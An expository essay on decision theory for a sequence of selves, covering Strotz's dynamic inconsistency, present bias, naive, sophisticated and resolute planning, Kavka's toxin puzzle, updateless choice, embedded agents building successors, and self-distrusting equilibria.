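# Successor agents: decision theory for a sequence of selves

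## Later selves as successor agents

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person but sometimes a firm or a computer program. Textbooks begin with a single choice, but most agents make many, and what they can do on Tuesday depends on what they did on Monday. One way to model this, which goes back to work in game theory and economics in the 1950s, is to treat the agent at each moment of choice as a separate decision-maker, who takes over a situation from the previous one and leaves a situation for the next. Economists have used such models to study saving, philosophers to study weakness of will, and artificial intelligence researchers to study programs that rewrite themselves or build other programs.

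Here, a *self* is an agent at one decision point. Its *successor* is the agent that acts next. This may be the same person the following morning, a modified version of the same program, or a separate agent that the first one built.

### A decision in two steps

A woman has to be up at six. Tonight she can leave her alarm clock by the bed or put it across the room. If the clock is by the bed, at six she can get up, or switch it off and sleep on. If it is across the room, she has to walk to it, and the walk wakes her enough that she stays up. The numbers below measure how much tonight's self values each outcome. She would most like to get up without the cold walk.

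```
Tonight
 |-- clock by the bed ------- 6 a.m. --|-- get up      10
 |                                     |-- sleep on     2
 |
 |-- clock across the room -- 6 a.m. ----- get up       8
```

A *history* is the route an agent took to a given point in such a tree. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, define it as the sequence of the agent's acts and observations so far. A *plan* specifies what to do at every later decision point the agent may reach; Rapsch (2025), in *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability*, uses the phrase "complete contingent plan of action". The woman has three plans: clock by the bed and get up, clock by the bed and sleep on, or clock across the room.

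She can solve the problem by choosing a whole plan once. The three plans are worth 10, 2 and 8, so she chooses the one worth 10, leaving the clock by the bed and intending to get up.

She can also choose one act at a time, by *backward induction*. She starts with the last decision, predicts what the self who faces it will do, treats that choice as fixed, and moves to the decision before it. If the six o'clock self values the outcomes as she does tonight, it will get up, since 10 is more than 2. Leaving the clock by the bed is then worth 10 and the alternative 8, so she reaches the same answer as before.

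The two methods give different answers when the selves disagree. Suppose that at six, under a warm blanket, she values sleeping on at 9 and getting up at 5. The best whole plan is still the one worth 10, but her self at six won't carry it out, so she ends up with 2 if she starts on it. If she uses backward induction, she puts the clock across the room and gets 8. The plan that tonight's self judged best lacks *dynamic consistency*, meaning that a later self will not follow it.

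Philosophers usually tell this story about Ulysses, who can sail past the sirens unrestrained or have his crew tie him to the mast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives him a decision tree with the same shape as the one above, with humiliation in place of the cold floor. Hardly anyone denies that he is wise to choose the mast, but some philosophers hold that he falls short as an agent because his present self has to play against his future self. He chooses well at the first decision point but gets a worse result over the whole voyage than one that was open to him.

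### Expected utility and discounting

Tonight's self will seldom be certain what the six o'clock self will do. The standard way to handle this is to calculate *expected utility* by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. If she gives herself a chance *p* of getting up, leaving the clock by the bed is worth 10*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 8*p*. That exceeds 8 only when *p* is above three quarters.

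The numbers come from preferences over gambles. On a scale where the worst outcome is 2 and the best is 10, rating the clock across the room at 8 means she is indifferent between it and a lottery with a three-in-four chance of the best outcome and a one-in-four chance of the worst. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that anyone whose preferences over lotteries obey a few axioms chooses as if maximising the expected value of numbers like these, called expected utility.

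A model needs a rule for weighing benefits that arrive at different times. *Exponential discounting* multiplies a benefit that is *t* periods away by δ<sup>*t*</sup>, where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ at 0.9 and periods of one day, a benefit of 100 counts as 90 if it comes tomorrow and 81 if it comes the day after. Each day's delay reduces its value by the same fraction however far off the benefit is, so the approach of a date cannot by itself reverse a preference. It can under present bias, which Collins sets out in *Sophisticated present bias* as an extra factor β that shrinks everything later than now. A moving horizon can also lead to reversals. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent who always looks a fixed number of steps ahead will change its plans as new steps come into view, while an agent who plans up to a fixed final date will not.

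Adding up benefits period by period has its own problem, because the totals can rank two lives differently depending on where the zero of the scale is set. *Aggregating utility across time* (Schwarz 2024) compares a long life of eleven stages worth 1 each with a short life of one stage worth 10. The long life is better, 11 to 10. Subtracting 2 from every stage shifts the zero of the scale, which normally makes no difference to a utility function, but here the long life falls to −11 and the short one to 8. Schwarz concludes that utility should attach to the entire sequence of stages, as the agent ranks such sequences at the time of choosing. The problem arises whenever an act affects how many later selves there will be.

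### Causal, evidential and updateless choice

Calculating expected utility requires the probability of an outcome "if I do this", and decision theorists interpret that phrase in different ways. Their interpretations lead to different choices in Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to also take an open box holding a thousand dollars.

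A *causal* agent judges an act by what it would cause, without changing its beliefs about anything the act cannot affect. In Newcomb's problem, it takes both boxes because its choice cannot change what is in the closed one.

An *evidential* agent weighs outcomes by how likely they are given that it acts in a certain way, whether or not the act causes them. It takes only the closed box, because doing so is strong evidence that the million is inside it.

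An *updateless* agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning what it now knows. It also takes only the closed box, because it would have wanted the predictor to find that policy.

Wei Dai invented the updateless theory, according to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*. The theory puts an earlier self's judgment in charge of a later self. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates it with a card game. Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it to Bob, who cannot see her but reasons well about her. Bob states a probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. When her card is low, she would like to show it, because Bob would then say 0 and she would lose nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, so she will lose a dollar on every high card and 50 cents on average. If she never shows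 a card, Bob says one half and she loses 25 cents whatever she draws.

Before the draw, Alice wants to keep her card hidden, but once she holds a low card, she wants to show it. Both selves value money in the same way and disagree only because the later one has seen the card. Under updateless choice, Alice does what the earlier self prefers. Demski and Garrabrant stress that this requires the earlier self to foresee every situation that might arise, whereas a realistic agent sometimes has to think of possibilities it had never considered.

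### One player for each decision point

Backward induction already treats the six o'clock self as someone whose behaviour tonight's self can predict but not dictate. We can make this literal by analysing the decision tree as a game, with a separate player at each decision point who has the preferences the agent will have there. If the agent cannot tell two points apart, one player covers both. The game theorist Harold Kuhn described this idea in a side remark in a 1953 paper. *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem* (2020) reports that he brought in these agents to "personalize the interpretation" and did not build on them.

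Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call this the multiselves approach in *Imperfect-Recall Games*. It assumes that an agent at one decision point has no influence over what it does at the others. The solution is then an *intrapersonal equilibrium*, a pattern of choices in which each self does best given what it expects the other selves to do. In the alarm game, tonight's player moves the clock away from the bed because the six o'clock player would sleep on if it stayed there. The approach also extends to several people. *Variance strikes back* (2025) requires a pattern from which no person gains by departing, given what the other people do, and from which no temporal self of any person wants to depart.

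According to Schwarz, combining the construction with utility over whole sequences makes every decision problem a one-shot problem. The agent's later choices are then uncertain facts about the world, like the weather.

Two selves with identical goals can do far worse choosing separately than a single planner would, as a game from Tewolde and colleagues shows. An agent chooses left or right, then chooses again having forgotten the first choice (imperfect recall). The payoff is 2 for two rights, 1 for two lefts, and 0 for a mismatch. Going right twice is best, and an agent choosing a whole plan would do so. But when each self chooses separately, going left twice is also an equilibrium, because a self that expects the other to go left does best by going left too. This remains true even if the payoff for two rights is raised from 2 to a million.

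Memory removes the trap, since the second self can see what the first one did and match it. But a self's choice can still be scored either from the start of the game or from the moment the self acts. Suppose the first self goes left only once in a thousand times. For a second self in that rare case, matching is worth 1, but measured from the start it is worth a thousandth. If the first self never goes left, matching in that branch is worth nothing from the start, so a foolish plan for it would count as harmless. Tewolde and colleagues favour scoring from the start for AI systems and for teams. They allow that scoring from the present self's view, as the economist Robert Strotz did in 1955, may suit human beings better. The alarm example also uses the present self's view.

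### Is a later self just another agent?

Demski and Garrabrant carry the idea beyond people. Their subject is the embedded agent, one that is part of the world it acts on, unlike a chess player who stands outside the board. Such an agent can become more capable by learning, by making tools or by making another agent, and in each case it needs the more capable thing to serve its goals. They write that to an embedded agent "the future self is not privileged". Tomorrow's self is one more part of the environment that today's acts will affect. Building a successor that shares one's goals and keeping one's own goals the same over time are therefore, at bottom, the same problem. (Researchers use the word tiling for the property that an agent approves of successors that share its own decision rule.)

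Royal succession is an example that doesn't involve computers. The old king may be unable to write out exactly what he wants, and an heir is of little use unless he or she can deal with matters the king never understood. A parent who hopes to hold the same values at seventy is in a similar position. Creating a successor and becoming a later self feel different to people because they change all the time but cannot copy themselves and edit the copy. That difference comes from what humans find easy, not from the problem itself.

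Several philosophers think this picture leaves out what makes something an agent. Ferrero (2022), in *The Structures of Temporally Extended Agents*, imagines an agent that exists only long enough to perform one basic action. It may care about the distant future and calculate brilliantly, but its plans can only be "ballistic", meaning that it sets events going and can't steer them afterwards. Completing them depends on later agents, who may refuse to cooperate or may do what the plan requires for unrelated reasons of their own.

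In Ferrero's view, persistence alone does not solve this. A pigeon pecking seeds persists, and the pecking benefits it for hours, but the pigeon has no conception of the activity as something that lasts. Agency that truly extends over time requires the earlier and later selves to share one practical standpoint that spans them all. Ferrero uses "temporal selves" to mean the short, moving stretches of time within which a person can directly form a belief or carry out an act. These selves overlap and are parts of a longer-lived agent. Gold (2013) makes a related complaint in *Team Reasoning, Framing, and Self-Control*, that the standard framework contains only transient agents, so self-control is limited to what the present agent can do to change the next one's incentives or options.

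The objection threatens the multiselves approach less than it threatens Hedden's stronger thesis in *Time-slice rationality*. The approach needs little more than the claim that a person can exercise control only in the present, which Ferrero grants. A self in the model lasts as long as it takes to make one decision, so it need not be instantaneous. Hedden's thesis is that, for purposes of rational evaluation, the relation between two time-slices of one person is not importantly different from the relation between time-slices of two different people. But if a shared standpoint is part of what makes a plan mine, then tomorrow's self is bound to my plan in a way that a stranger is not, and a model with separate players leaves out that difference.

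Thomas Schelling, the economist who made the alarm clock a standard example, declined in a Tanner Lecture on Human Values to take a position on whether there really are two selves. He observed only that the ways people cope with losing command of themselves are much like the ways one person exercises command over another.

### How an earlier self shapes a later one

An earlier self can use what economists call a *commitment device* to change what a later self is able to do, or what each option will bring. Schelling (1980) had heard of a corporate dining room that removed options by taking lunch orders by telephone at 9:30, soon after breakfast, and serving nothing else at noon. Decision Science News describes a clock, invented as an April Fools' joke, that changes payoffs by donating money to the owner's most hated cause whenever the owner presses snooze. In the alarm example, this works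 better than moving the clock. If the donation takes 5 from the value of sleeping on, the six o'clock self compares 4 for sleeping on with 5 for getting up, and gets up. Tonight's self receives the full 10 because the clock stays by the bed and no donation is made.

The earlier self can also influence what the later one knows. Schelling mentions people who are always late and set their watches ahead in the hope of fooling themselves. This works only if the later self has forgotten the change or doesn't bother to correct for it. Designers can also deliberately withhold information from a machine. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of an AI driving assistant that has to judge a driver's skill, though its designers, to protect privacy, forbid it to store information about that driver.

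Finally, the earlier self can alter what the later one wants or how it decides. The sirens' song changes what Ulysses wants, against his interest. A person can change her own wants on purpose by taking up a pleasant early-morning habit, and if the habit lowers the value of sleeping on from 9 to 4, she needs no device. Changing the decision rule leaves the wants as they are. If Alice is told about the card game a day ahead, she would do well to become someone who sticks to the policy that looked best before the draw. For a person, that may be a matter of character or training. A program with access to its own code could make the change directly, and LessWrong's entry notes that a dynamically inconsistent AI system has an incentive to do so, although such self-modification is inherently risky.

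## Naive, sophisticated and resolute planning

The woman with the alarm clock changes her mind at six because the bed is warm. A person can also abandon a plan when nothing has changed except the date. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked when this will happen. He considered a person who has a fixed stock of something to consume over several years, chooses the best way to spread it out, and can reconsider later. There is no uncertainty, so everything turns out as the person expected.

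### Why plans come apart

Strotz might look forward to champagne on 26 September because that is his birthday, or because the day is near. He gives his birthday the same weight whenever he thinks about it. Only weights that depend on nearness can lead him to change his plan, because they shift as the day approaches.

Suppose a person gives weight λ(*d*) to a benefit *d* years away. In 1956, a person dividing consumption between 1957 and 1958 compares λ(1) with λ(2). When 1957 arrives, the same two years have the weights λ(0) and λ(1). The person will still agree with the earlier division only if the ratio of the weights is unchanged, that is, if λ(2)/λ(1) = λ(1)/λ(0). For the person to keep agreeing with the plan at every date, each further year of delay must multiply the weight by the same factor *k*, which gives exponential discounting, λ(*d*) = *k*<sup>*d*</sup>. Strotz proved that no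 other way of discounting by distance leaves a person content with the original plan.

Present bias violates the condition. If β is 1/2 and there is no other discounting, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and so on. In 1956 the agent gives 1957 and 1958 equal weight, but in 1957 it gives the current year twice the weight of 1958. Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, trace this formula to Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak in 1968. He and Zhou (2021), in *Who Are I*, mention another source of trouble, preferences that distort probabilities. They cite Nicholas Barberis's finding that a naive gambler will accept a run of unfavourable bets and leave once ahead, as people often do in casinos.

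A person making a *naive choice* follows the plan that looks best now, without foreseeing that later selves may abandon it. Each time they reconsider, they drop the old plan and make a new one. Strotz called such a person a spendthrift, because people who overweight the near future keep planning to start saving next month. He supposed that most of us are born this way and that parents and social pressure teach us to act as if we discounted at a constant rate, but he did not test the idea.

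### Binding the later self, or planning around it

Strotz saw two remedies for a person who does notice. One is a commitment device, such as a Christmas savings club with a poor rate of return, a firm that manages an actor's money, a debt that the borrower cannot escape, or enlistment in the army. Strotz himself took his salary in twelve monthly instalments instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. He expected people to regret such arrangements later, at least for a moment, since they only need to bind a later self who would otherwise not comply.

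He was puzzled that people don't bind themselves more often. His explanation was that tastes and opportunities change in ways nobody foresees, so people will also give something up to keep their options open. Moving the alarm clock across the room is a small sacrifice partly because little can happen overnight that would make staying in bed the right choice. Locking up one's savings for thirty years is much riskier.

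The other remedy is *sophisticated choice*, or planning by backward induction. Strotz called it consistent planning and described the task as finding "the best plan among those that he will actually follow".

An observer can distinguish naive from sophisticated people by offering them a way to restrict their later options. Gul and Pesendorfer compare savings that the owner can spend at any time with savings that stay locked until a later date. A naive saver who intends to wait sees no advantage in the lock, but a sophisticated saver may strictly prefer the locked account. That preference shows that the saver expects to spend the money if it is available. A change of mind is weaker evidence. Strack and Taubinsky show that the reversals economists most often observe are compatible with time-consistent preferences.

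A preference for locked savings accounts has more than one explanation. Economists usually say that the lock helps the earlier self and hurts the later one. Gul and Pesendorfer suggest that the person may rank the options the same way throughout: locked savings are best, spending accessible savings comes next, and holding on to accessible savings is worst, because resisting the temptation to spend them is too unpleasant. Both explanations predict the same behaviour, so choices alone can't settle whether a commitment device overrules a later self or spares a single self the struggle against temptation.

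Strotz doubted that anyone could say whose wishes ought to prevail. "The individual over time is an infinity of individuals," he wrote, and comparing their welfare raises the same problems as comparing the welfare of different people. He did suggest letting people bind themselves, as long as the binding starts a couple of years away. In 1955, Mr. Smith could judge fairly between the Mr. Smith of 1960 and the Mr. Smith of 1970, because neither year was close enough to tempt him.

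### The four-week task

In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin compared naive and sophisticated people who must do something exactly once. In their example, quoted in *Getting rational now or later*, someone who goes to the cinema every Saturday must skip one film to write a report due within four weeks. The films are mediocre, then good, then great, and the last one stars Johnny Depp. In *Behavioral Economics*, Bushong (2025) gives the costs of skipping them as 3, 5, 8 and 13, with β = 1/2 and δ = 1, so the only discounting comes from present bias.

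An unbiased agent compares the burdens of 3, 5, 8 and 13 without discounting any of them and writes the report in week 1. A biased agent gives full weight to the burden of acting now but only half weight to any later burden.

| Week | Cost of acting now | Half the later cost the naive agent expects | Naive agent | Half the later cost the sophisticated agent expects | Sophisticated agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
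| 1 | 3 | 2.5 (week 2) | waits | 2.5 (week 2) | waits |
| 2 | 5 | 4 (week 3) | waits | 6.5 (week 4) | writes the report |
| 3 | 8 | 6.5 (week 4) | waits | 6.5 (week 4) | would wait |
| 4 | 13 | none | has to write it | none | would have to write it |

The sophisticated agent works backwards. Its week 3 self would wait, since the cost of 13 in week 4 feels like 6.5, which is less than 8. Its week 2 self foresees this and writes the report at a cost of 5, since the week 4 cost feels like 6.5 to it too. The week 1 self can therefore safely leave the report for a week. The naive agent makes a different choice only in week 2, when it wrongly expects its week 3 self to write the report, and that mistake raises the final cost from 5 to 13.

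A partly naive agent can make the same mistake. Suppose it knows that its later selves will be biased but thinks their β is 0.65 when it is 0.5. In week 1, it predicts that the next self will compare 5 with 0.65 × 8, or 5.2, and write the report, so it waits. In week 2, it predicts that the next self will compare 8 with 0.65 × 13, or 8.45, and write the report, so it waits again. But the week 3 self compares 8 with 0.5 × 13, or 6.5, and also waits, so the agent has to write the report in week 4 and miss the Johnny Depp film.

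Sophistication can also do harm. Suppose the example involves pleasures instead of costs, and the agent has a ticket for only one of the four films, which are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 in weekly order. An unbiased agent waits for the last. The naive agent plans to do the same and waits for two weeks, because half of 13 is more than 3 or 5, but it gives in in week 3, because 8 is more than 6.5. The sophisticated agent foresees that it would give in then. Its week 2 self would therefore compare 5 with half of 8 and go at once, so its week 1 self compares 3 with half of 5 and goes to the mediocre film.

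O'Donoghue and Rabin call acting too soon "preproperation", the opposite of procrastination. According to *Naive QH Discounting* (2024), the standard for both is what an agent with the same δ but no bias would do. O'Donoghue and Rabin regard that agent as the person's long-run self. They found that a small bias can severely harm only naive people when costs are immediate, and only sophisticated people when rewards are immediate. He and Zhou conclude that no common standard ranks either type above the other.

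### When no plan is best

Consistent planning assumes that one of the plans that later selves will carry out is at least as good as all the others. Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari showed in 1973 that this can be false. Gul and Pesendorfer give a version with four periods, β at 1/2, and utility equal to the amount consumed:

- In period 1, the agent picks a number γ from 0.4 to 0.8 and consumes 1 − γ.
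- In period 2, it can consume 0.4, followed by 1 in each of the last two periods. Or it can consume 1 and leave a further choice to period 3.
- In period 3, if that choice arises, it can consume γ and then nothing, or nothing and then 1.

The period 3 self compares γ with half of 1, so it takes γ if γ is above 0.5 and waits if γ is below 0.5. If γ is exactly 0.5, it is indifferent, and by convention it does what the period 2 self prefers, which is to wait.

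The period 2 self values the steady option at 0.4 + 1 = 1.4. If γ is above 0.5, consuming 1 straight away is worth 1 + γ/2, which is never more than 1.4, so the period 2 self chooses the steady option. If γ is 0.5 or less, the period 3 self will wait, and consuming 1 straight away is worth 1.5.

The period 1 self therefore gets 2.2 − γ if γ is above 0.5, and 2 − γ otherwise. It wants γ to be as small as possible while staying above 0.5. Choosing 0.51 gives 1.69 and choosing 0.501 gives 1.699, but at 0.5 the value drops to 1.5. For any γ above 0.5 that the agent picks, a value closer to 0.5 would be better.

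Peleg and Yaari's remedy was to seek an intrapersonal equilibrium instead. They let each self respond to the whole history of options the agent has faced, as well as to what it has consumed. An indifferent self can then break the tie differently after different histories. If the period 3 self takes γ when γ is exactly 0.5, the period 2 self chooses the steady option, and the period 1 self can pick 0.5 and get 1.7. Gul and Pesendorfer object that under this remedy a small change in the options often causes a sudden jump in behaviour.

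The difficulty arises from choices over a continuous range, so a person choosing among a handful of acts can still follow Strotz's advice. If γ had to be a whole number of hundredths, for example, 0.51 would be best. Within continuous models the difficulty is widespread. Gul and Pesendorfer prove that with more than three periods and a persistent bias, some decision problems will have no best plan. However, Bernheim and Ray (1986), in *On the Existence of Markov-Consistent Plans Under Production Uncertainty*, found that the problem disappears over a finite horizon when production is uncertain.

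### The potential addict

A more ordinary drawback of sophisticated choice is that the agent gives up the plan it likes best. The economist Peter Hammond illustrated this in 1976 with the example of a potential addict.

```
Now
 |-- abstain ---------------------------- second best
 |
 |-- try the drug ---- later --|-- stop   best
                               |-- go on  worst
```

The labels give the agent's ranking at the start. It is curious about the drug and would like to try it once, but would rather abstain than become addicted. After trying the drug, it will prefer to keep using it rather than stop.

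A naive agent tries the drug, intending to stop, and becomes an addict. A sophisticated agent foresees this and abstains. *Resolute choice* means carrying out an earlier plan because the agent adopted it, even if it would choose differently when deciding afresh. A resolute agent tries the drug and then stops.

### The argument for resolute choice

The philosophers Edward McClennen and David Gauthier argued that resolute choice can be rational. Verbeek's *Justifying Rational Choice* sets out the case on a tree of the same shape as Hammond's, using three conditions that McClennen formulated. The first is dynamic consistency. The second, which Verbeek calls normal and extensive form coincidence, is that an agent should aim for the same outcome whether it chooses a whole plan at the start or chooses step by step. The third, *separability*, is that the rest of a plan is acceptable only if the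 agent would choose it as a new plan from that point on.

An agent with stable preferences can meet all these conditions, but the potential addict cannot. Naive choice violates dynamic consistency. Sophisticated choice violates coincidence, because the agent would pick "try and stop" from a list but abstains when it has to act in steps. Resolute choice violates separability. The argument for preferring it runs as follows:

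1. A way of choosing is rational if it serves the agent's own goals better than the alternatives do.
2. Naive choice leads to addiction, the worst outcome.
3. Sophisticated choice leads to abstaining, the second best.
4. Nothing outside the agent prevents it from trying the drug and stopping. That plan seems out of reach only because the agent accepts separability, and so expects its later self to choose afresh.
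5. An agent that rejects separability can carry out the plan and get the best outcome.
6. So the agent should reject separability and choose resolutely.

Verbeek doubts that the argument has identified a best outcome. Stopping is best when all three outcomes are available, but going on is better when only two remain, and it is unclear why the ranking of three should take precedence. He gives an example without drugs, in which an agent chooses among gambles to minimise its greatest possible regret, where regret is the gap between what a gamble pays and what the best available alternative would have paid.

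| Gamble | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 | Greatest regret, all three available | Greatest regret, only A and C available |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $5 | $2 | $10 | 8 | 8 |
| B | $10 | $5 | $1 | 9 | |
| C | $0 | $10 | $4 | 10 | 6 |

The agent picks A from the full list of gambles and C once B is removed. In pairwise comparisons, it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so there is no best gamble for resolute choice to secure.

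McClennen's own claim was narrower. By Verbeek's account, he would call an outcome best only if the earlier and later selves can agree on it, and the addict's selves cannot. The alarm example comes closer to meeting this condition, although the woman's morning self would most like to keep sleeping. Both selves prefer getting up with the clock beside the bed to getting up after a cold walk to reach it, so both think she does better if she can keep to her plan without the device.

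### The toxin puzzle

The philosopher Gregory Kavka published a harder test in 1983. A rich eccentric offers a million dollars to someone who, at midnight tonight, intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin causes a day of illness but no lasting harm. The eccentric can detect intentions and will pay in the morning, before it is time to drink. The rules forbid commitment devices, such as hiring someone to enforce the plan.

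A sophisticated agent foresees that by the afternoon it will either have the money or not, and will have no reason to drink the toxin in either case, so it can't intend to drink it. A naive agent might plan to drink it, but Verbeek expects the eccentric to recognise that a naive agent's plans are worthless. A resolute agent gets the million and then drinks the toxin.

In Hammond's example, carrying out the plan produces the outcome the agent wanted. Here, drinking produces only illness, and the money comes from being the kind of agent that would drink. The puzzle is therefore close to Alice's card game. An updateless agent would also drink, even if it had never formed the plan, because it would have chosen that policy beforehand.

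The objection is that the self who holds the vial in the afternoon prefers not to drink and has no reason to comply. The earlier self had a reason to form the intention, but that reason no longer applies. Kavka concluded that people cannot form an intention just because having it would benefit them, since intentions depend on reasons for the act itself.

Gauthier replied that the agent should assess its course of action as a whole. In the afternoon it should compare drinking the toxin with never having adopted the plan, and getting a million dollars and a day's illness is much better than getting neither. But the agent could also pour the toxin away and keep the money, and Gauthier's comparison does not explain why it should ignore that option.

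Another possible reply is that a resolute agent does not prefer to deviate, because adopting the plan has changed what it wants. If so, the afternoon self has a reason to drink, but the earlier self has merely altered the later one's wants, which a sophisticated agent can also do if it has the means. Other defences appeal to the agent's reputation with itself, to team reasoning among its selves, or to Michael Bratman's theory of intention.

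David Velleman disputes the argument's first premise. Choosing an act is a practical matter, so success is a fair test of it. But he thinks that identifying the rational way of choosing is a theoretical matter, like working out what is true. If we chose a procedure for its benefits, we would need a rational procedure for making that choice, so we would already need to know which procedure is rational. Verbeek replies for the pragmatist that this begs the question only for someone who already thinks that accepting a procedure is a matter of truth.

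Gauthier held that belief and action differ in this respect. Someone in Stalin's Russia might see that her life would go better if she believed everything the Party claimed, against the evidence. But nobody who recognises, at the moment of acting, that an act will make her life go better can still think it rational to refrain. Verbeek replies that Gauthier has drawn the comparison wrongly. Success is to action what truth is to belief, and nobody can knowingly gain a true belief by ignoring the evidence either. He concludes that a rational procedure can fail and an irrational one can succeed. If he is right, the million dollars shows that it pays to be resolute, but not that it is rational, as McClennen and Gauthier need it to show.

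### Plans one can choose and plans one can carry out

The addict's difficulty begins with a change in preferences. Schwarz, in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, finds that agents who follow causal decision theory (CDT) can face a gap between planning and acting even when their basic desires never change. A plan is *rationally choosable* if the agent could rationally pick it from a list of whole plans. It is *rationally implementable* if, at each decision point, the agent could rationally do what the plan specifies.

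Schwarz's example adapts one of Arif Ahmed's. A predictor has put $100 in a closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. An open box is empty. The agent may take one box, take both, or let a fair coin decide. The predictor can foresee the agent's choice but not how the coin will land. Then, before looking inside the closed box, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

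Suppose the agent chooses a whole plan at the start. Taking one box and betting that the prediction was right would bring $125. But once the agent has settled on this plan, it is sure that the closed box holds $100, so it would do better to take both boxes and bet that the prediction was wrong, for $175. If it settles on that instead, the predictor will have foreseen it and left the box empty, and the agent will lose $25. The only plan that still looks best after the agent has chosen it is to toss the coin and bet that the prediction was wrong, which is worth $75 on average.

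An agent that makes the two decisions separately does better. Schwarz argues that it should take one box and then bet that the prediction was right, which leaves it with $125. By the time it bets, it can no longer change how many boxes it took, so it isn't tempted by the $175.

The agent in this example should decline to bind its later choice even if it could, because the predictor gives worse options to agents that control both choices at once. In Strotz's examples, by contrast, a person who can bind a later self without giving anything up benefits from doing so. Schwarz grants that situations like this one are unusual. The example also depends on a version of causal theory in which the agent picks the best of the choices that remain stable once made. Under a more permissive version, which allows any stable choice, the agent can carry out the coin-tossing plan.

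### Whose values count

Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, denies that a sequence of acts can be rational or irrational. What a person ought to do, in the sense that guides action, depends on her present mental state, so her options must be things she can do and believes she can do. Hedden argues that only decisions she can make now qualify. Tonight, her options include deciding to get up at six, but not actually getting up at six. In evaluating that decision, she should consider any doubt that she will follow through.

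On this view, nobody can criticise the naive agent in the four-week task for the delay as a whole. Each decision to wait was reasonable given what the agent believed, and any fault lies in a belief, such as the forecast in week 2 that next week's self would write the report. Resolute choice loses its main support, because the argument for it compares the results of whole sequences of acts. An earlier plan can still matter, but only through what the present self remembers, believes and wants. A person who breaks every resolution she makes need not be irrational, provided she breaks each one for a reason she has at that moment.

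The philosopher Richard Pettigrew also leaves the decision to the present self, but says it should rate each outcome by a weighted average of the values that its past, present and future selves assign. It may give less weight to selves with whom it has less in common. In the alarm example, with the clock by the bed, tonight's self values getting up at 10 and sleeping on at 2, while the six o'clock self values them at 5 and 9. With equal weights, the averages are 7.5 for getting up and 5.5 for sleeping on, so both selves favour getting up. The six o'clock self will sleep on only if it gives its own values more than two thirds of the weight. The calculation assumes that both selves' values are on the same scale, and Strotz thought such comparisons were as troublesome between selves as between people.

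## Trust and distrust between successive selves

Strotz's spendthrift fails because present and later selves want different things. Selves that want the same thing can also fail each other if each expects the others to fail. *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria*, a 2026 forum post from the AI safety training programme MATS, gives the example of Dean, who thinks of himself as hard-working. He would get more done if he went to bed early and worked the next day. But he doesn't believe that tomorrow's Dean would use the rest, so he stays up late, and does the same the next night.

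### A pattern held together by distrust

The post sets out a formal model of this failure. In each of infinitely many periods, the agent picks one act from the same finite list. Each act has a fixed value, and a sequence of acts is worth the discounted sum of those values. Each self is a rule that takes the history so far and returns an act. It also assigns probabilities to the rules its successors might follow. A self maximises if, given these probabilities and the actual history, it could not raise the expected value by following a different rule while every other self stayed the same. The agent is "locally rational" if all its selves maximise. The selves all value outcomes in the same way, and none of them has a present bias.

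In the post's example, every self is certain, correctly, about what its successors would do. The agent still does badly, because each self follows a strict regimen under threat of endless punishment. A small case of this kind has three acts, worth 0, 1 and 2. Every self plays 1 as long as all earlier selves have played 1. After any other act, all later selves play 0 forever.

A self that plays 1 can expect 1 + δ + δ<sup>2</sup> + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − δ). If it plays 2, it gets 2 and its successors add nothing. Playing 2 therefore gains nothing when δ is at least 1/2, because 1/(1 − δ) is then at least 2. With δ at 0.9, keeping to the pattern is worth 10 and breaking it is worth 2, so no self breaks it. An agent that always played 2 would get 20.

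The selves in this example have correct beliefs. But selves that only imagined the threat would behave the same way, and because none of them would ever play 2, they would never find out they were wrong. Dean may be in this position. He never goes to bed early, so he never learns whether he would work the next day.

### Why the threat is empty

Local rationality places no limits on what selves would do after histories that never arise. Suppose the first self plays 2 anyway. The pattern now requires the second self to play 0, and the second self expects its successors to play 0 whatever it does. It can get 0 by conforming or 2 by playing 2. It has the same goal as the first self and nothing to gain from punishing it, so it plays 2. The third self faces the same choice and does the same. If the first self foresees this, it has no reason to avoid playing 2.

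Game theorists say that such a threat is not credible, and they rule it out by requiring *subgame perfection*, which means each player's strategy must be a best reply after every possible history, including those the players would never bring about. A milder punishment fails too. Suppose the selves answer a 2 with a single 0 before going back to 1, and start the punishment again if anyone skips it. The self whose turn it is to play 0 can gain 2 by playing 2 instead, and it loses only δ, because the next self will play 0 where it would have played 1.

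No punishment can hold these selves to a poor pattern. This follows from a standard result, the *one-shot deviation principle*, which applies here if all the selves rank outcomes by the same discounted sum, the payoffs in each period stay within fixed bounds, and every self remembers the whole history. Under these conditions, a pattern is optimal if no self, after any history, could do better by changing only its own act. Even many selves changing together could not improve such a pattern.

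After any history, the pattern may fall short of the best the agent could achieve from there. For the proof, let *G* be the smallest number that this shortfall never exceeds. *G* is finite because payoffs are bounded and δ is below 1.

1. After any history, let the current self switch to the act that begins the best plan, and let everyone else keep to the pattern.
2. From the next period on, the agent falls short by at most *G*, which counts as δ*G* today. One switch therefore brings the agent within δ*G* of the best.
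3. By assumption, no single switch improves on the pattern, so the pattern was already within δ*G* of the best.
4. This is true after every history, so *G* is no greater than δ*G*. With δ below 1, *G* must be 0.

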